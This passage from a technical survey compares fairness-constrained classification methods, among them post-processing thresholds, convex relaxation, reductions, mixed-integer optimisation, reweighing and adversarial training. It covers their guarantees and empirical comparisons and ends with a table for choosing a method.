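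Tiny random noise breaks ties. For two classes and demographic parity with hidden group membership, the rule reduces to a threshold for each person, which is the average of the groups' thresholds weighted by the person's probability of belonging to each group. If the programme gives thresholds of 0.6 for group B and 0.4 for group A, someone with an 80% chance of belonging to B has a threshold of 0.56.

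Errors in the label model affect only accuracy. The excess risk is at most the sum, over the classes, of the average absolute error in the estimated risks. For example, if a binary model's probabilities are off by 0.02 on average, the error rate is at most 4 percentage points above the optimum.

Errors in the membership model can also cause unfairness, especially towards a small group. If a group makes up 10% of the population, an average error of 0.01 in the membership probability can push the gap above its limit by up to 2 × 0.01/0.1 = 0.2. Calibration lowers this risk. If the membership probabilities are right on average among people who receive the same predictions, the gap stays within its limit even if individual probabilities are wrong.

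Unlabelled data also help when group membership is visible. In *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) estimate each group's true positive rate by weighting every person by their predicted probability of a positive label. In the credit study, a lender could then set the thresholds using all borrowers under 25, instead of only the 217 known to be delinquent. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the predicted probabilities. As the data grow, their method converges to the best fair classifier in both risk and fairness. They object that results for convex approximations don't show how the solution relates to the real error rate. The calibration inequality of Song and colleagues now partly answers this objection, but only at a fixed λ.

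### A guarantee for finite samples

These methods meet the tolerance only approximately, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows. Hou and Zhang instead require the true gap to stay within τ with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution of the data. They fix the fitted probabilities and use separate data to choose a single number, the penalty t on the gap, however complex the original model is. They take the smallest t for which the measured gap is below τ minus a safety margin.

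For equal opportunity, the published margin is approximately

189/√n_A + 189/√n_B

at 95% confidence, where n_A and n_B count the people with positive labels. This is unusable in practice. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 57 million such people in each group, and the theorem also requires τ to be at least twice the margin. Hou and Zhang used a much smaller margin in their simulations because they expected this one to be too conservative. The theorem therefore doesn't certify those simulated results.

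Its more useful part concerns how accuracy depends on the data. Under regularity conditions, the excess risk is at most a constant times

|t|·m + e^(1+γ) + (|t|·v)^(1+γ).

Here m is the safety margin, e is the largest error in the label probabilities, and v is the largest error in the estimates of how each person affects the gap. The number γ is larger when fewer people are close to the decision boundary.

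For equal opportunity, |t| is at most 1 when membership is visible but can grow in proportion to 1/τ when it is hidden, so a tolerance of 0.05 can multiply the sampling error by about 20. With hidden membership, the classifier must also learn to predict membership, which adds to v. Hou and Zhang prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm with the same fairness guarantee can do better in the worst case. This limit also applies to convex relaxation, so changing the training method can't remove the extra error caused by hiding membership.

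### When good thresholds are not enough

Post-processing can use only the information in the original scores. If those scores come from a restricted model, training with the fairness constraint may work much better than post-processing, as Woodworth and colleagues first showed with constructed examples.

Suppose two groups are equally large, half of each group is qualified, and the model may use only one of two yes/no features. Within each group, each feature is equally reliable for qualified and unqualified people.

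| | Correct in A | Correct in B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Feature 2 | 88% | 88% | 88% |

Unconstrained training selects the first feature. To satisfy equalized odds, post-processing then has to reverse 20% of the decisions in B at random, which lowers accuracy to 80% in both groups. Training with the constraint selects the second feature and keeps accuracy at 88%. A more flexible model could use both features, and its scores would give post-processing more information.

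### Exact mixed-integer optimisation

Exact optimisation keeps each person's variable in the previous section's mixed-integer model at 0 or 1 instead of relaxing it. Deza and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even with a single threshold and no loss to minimise. Solvers use branch and bound. They fix one person's decision at 0 and then at 1, compute a lower bound on the objective for each case, and discard any case whose bound exceeds the objective value of the best classifier found so far. Repeating this on the remaining cases eventually proves that the best classifier found is optimal.

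The speed of exact optimisation depends on the lower bounds. The basic formulation starts with a bound no higher than the loss of a model trained without a fairness constraint, so the solver can discard very little. The conic relaxation from the previous section gives tighter bounds, and Deza and colleagues say that it makes "moderately-sized" problems solvable to optimality. In their CelebA comparison, the exact solution used 500 training examples. The credit study would need 150,000 yes/no variables for a single threshold, 300 times as many, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

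Exact optimisation produces a fixed rule that doesn't need group membership at decision time and has the lowest training loss for its training gap. This precision is partly wasted on small samples because the measured gap is noisy. With 250 people in each group and acceptance rates near 50%, its standard error is about 0.045. Exact optimisation is probably most useful for checking a relaxation on a small sample, since it shows how much accuracy the relaxation itself loses.

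### Changing the data or the network

Pre-processing changes the training data but not the learning algorithm. The best-known method, reweighing, weights each combination of group and label so that group and label are independent in the weighted data. Among the eight applicants, the qualified member of A and the unqualified member of B each get a weight of 2, and the other six get 2/3. Reweighing takes almost no computation and doesn't need group membership at decision time, but it doesn't guarantee fair decisions. A model flexible enough to fit all eight labels will make the same decisions with any positive weights. In adversarial training, which applies to neural networks, a second network is trained to predict group membership from the first network's internal features, and the first is trained to prevent this while still predicting the label. Xian and Zhao found this unstable because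 the two objectives conflict.

*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) adds a final layer that moves a batch of outputs to the nearest values satisfying a convex constraint. The guarantee is strict, but for classification it applies to mean scores. The eight applicants' original scores already have equal means, so the layer would change neither the scores nor the gap of 0.5. The layer also needs everyone's group membership at decision time, and a person's result can depend on who else is in the batch.

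### Head-to-head experiments

A comparison is misleading if one method starts from a better model, uses group membership when another doesn't, or reaches a different actual fairness gap. Five sets of experiments handle these problems differently.

Agarwal and colleagues compared their reduction with post-processing, reweighing and relabelling on Adult, COMPAS, Law School and the Dutch census. All methods could use group membership. The reduction matched or beat the others within statistical uncertainty. Reweighing gave efficient classifiers but often left a substantial fairness gap. Post-processing brought the gap close to zero, but sometimes made more errors than the reduction did at a statistically indistinguishable gap. Post-processing aimed only at exact parity, while the reduction ran at many tolerances, so the comparison gives little evidence about how post-processing would perform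 at a moderate tolerance.

Cruz and Hardt designed a much larger study to fix this. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records each. Most of the data came from US census surveys, with race as the protected attribute and equalized odds as the fairness target. On each of the five census tasks they tried 20 combinations of learner and fairness method, each with 50 random settings.

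To make the models comparable, they "unprocessed" each one by choosing the group thresholds that maximise accuracy with no fairness limit. They then took the most accurate model and post-processed it to meet fairness limits spaced 0.01 apart. On test data, this model matched or beat the accuracy of all 1,000 models at every gap size, within 95% confidence intervals. Exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as the boosted trees it was based on.

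The result is strong evidence for post-processing on large tabular datasets, with three qualifications. Group-specific thresholds need group membership at decision time, so the result doesn't extend to blind classifiers. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model had been trained with a fairness method, which suggests that such methods can improve the scores. And the study didn't include the linear or hinge constraints on a linear model. The method closest to a convex relaxation was FairGBM, which *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) describes as using smooth convex proxies in boosted trees. FairGBM and exponentiated gradient had the best trade-offs among the fairness methods, but neither beat post-processing.

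Xian and Zhao tested the blind case, in which no method sees group membership at decision time. They used the same types of model throughout and averaged over five random seeds. The datasets ranged from 5,278 COMPAS records to 1.66 million census records, and included 393,423 short biographies with 28 occupations. Methods that build fairness into training sometimes reached higher accuracy, but in most cases they couldn't reduce the gap as far as post-processing could, particularly with many classes. The reduction, limited to 50 rounds and two classes, took the longest to run. More rounds might have narrowed its gap further.

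Hou and Zhang's simulation shows why it matters to compare actual gaps. In each of 100 repetitions, three post-processing methods used the same fitted probabilities, with equal opportunity as the fairness criterion and group membership hidden. The second-to-last column gives the gap that 5% of the runs exceeded.

| Method | Limit requested | Average gap | Gap exceeded in 5% of runs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
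| Hou and Zhang | 0.08 | 0.043 | 0.091 | 31.2% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.097 | 0.202 | 27.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.082 | 0.157 | 27.8% |
| Hou and Zhang | 0.20 | 0.131 | 0.198 | 25.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.132 | 0.196 | 25.4% |

At a requested limit of 0.08, Hou and Zhang's method makes the most errors but is also the fairest. In the last two rows, where the real gaps are nearly equal, the error rates are almost the same. The advantage of Hou and Zhang's method over Chen and colleagues' is therefore its safety margin, which keeps the gap near or below the requested limit in about 95% of runs. It is also about 2 percentage points more accurate than Zeng and colleagues' method when 5% of runs exceed a gap of about 0.20.

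Results on small datasets are less clear. Asiaee and Aryan compared reweighing and exponentiated gradient over ten random splits of Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. For demographic parity, reweighing was often competitive, while exponentiated gradient could reach smaller gaps with a larger loss of accuracy. Rankings based on COMPAS and German Credit deserve little weight. Cruz and Hardt excluded COMPAS because of measurement biases and label leakage, and German Credit because it has only 1,000 records and doesn't reliably record sex.

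### Choosing a method

Post-processing is the best starting point for a large tabular dataset if the law allows separate thresholds for each group. It needs one good model and very little extra computation, and the fairness tolerance can be changed without retraining.

The case for convex relaxation is strongest when the classifier has to be a simple fixed rule, such as a points system with a few weights. The probabilities from such a rule may be too crude for post-processing, as in the example with two features. Unlike blind post-processing, relaxation also doesn't require the developer to estimate each applicant's group at decision time. This is an operational advantage, but it doesn't settle the legal question, because the weights of a relaxed model may still act as a proxy for group membership.

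| Method | Group membership at decision time | Main cost | Preferable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex relaxation | not needed | one short training run per λ, then a check of the real gap | the model must be a simple fixed rule, or a modest reduction in the gap is enough |
| Convex relaxation with λ chosen by the real gap, as in SearchFair | not needed | about a dozen training runs and extra data | the same model must reach a smaller gap |
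| Reductions | not needed | many training runs, usually random decisions | membership is hidden, the relaxation leaves too large a gap, and the learner accepts weights |
| Post-processing with visible membership | needed | one training run and a small optimisation problem | separate thresholds are lawful and the model predicts well |
| Post-processing with hidden membership | estimated from the features | a membership model and data to calibrate it | retraining is expensive and the features predict membership well |
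| Mixed-integer optimisation | not needed | computation that can grow exponentially | there are only hundreds of records, or a relaxation needs checking |
| Reweighing | not needed | almost none | a quick baseline is useful, or only the training data can change |
| Adversarial training | not needed | unstable training | the model is a neural network whose internal features should reveal little about membership |
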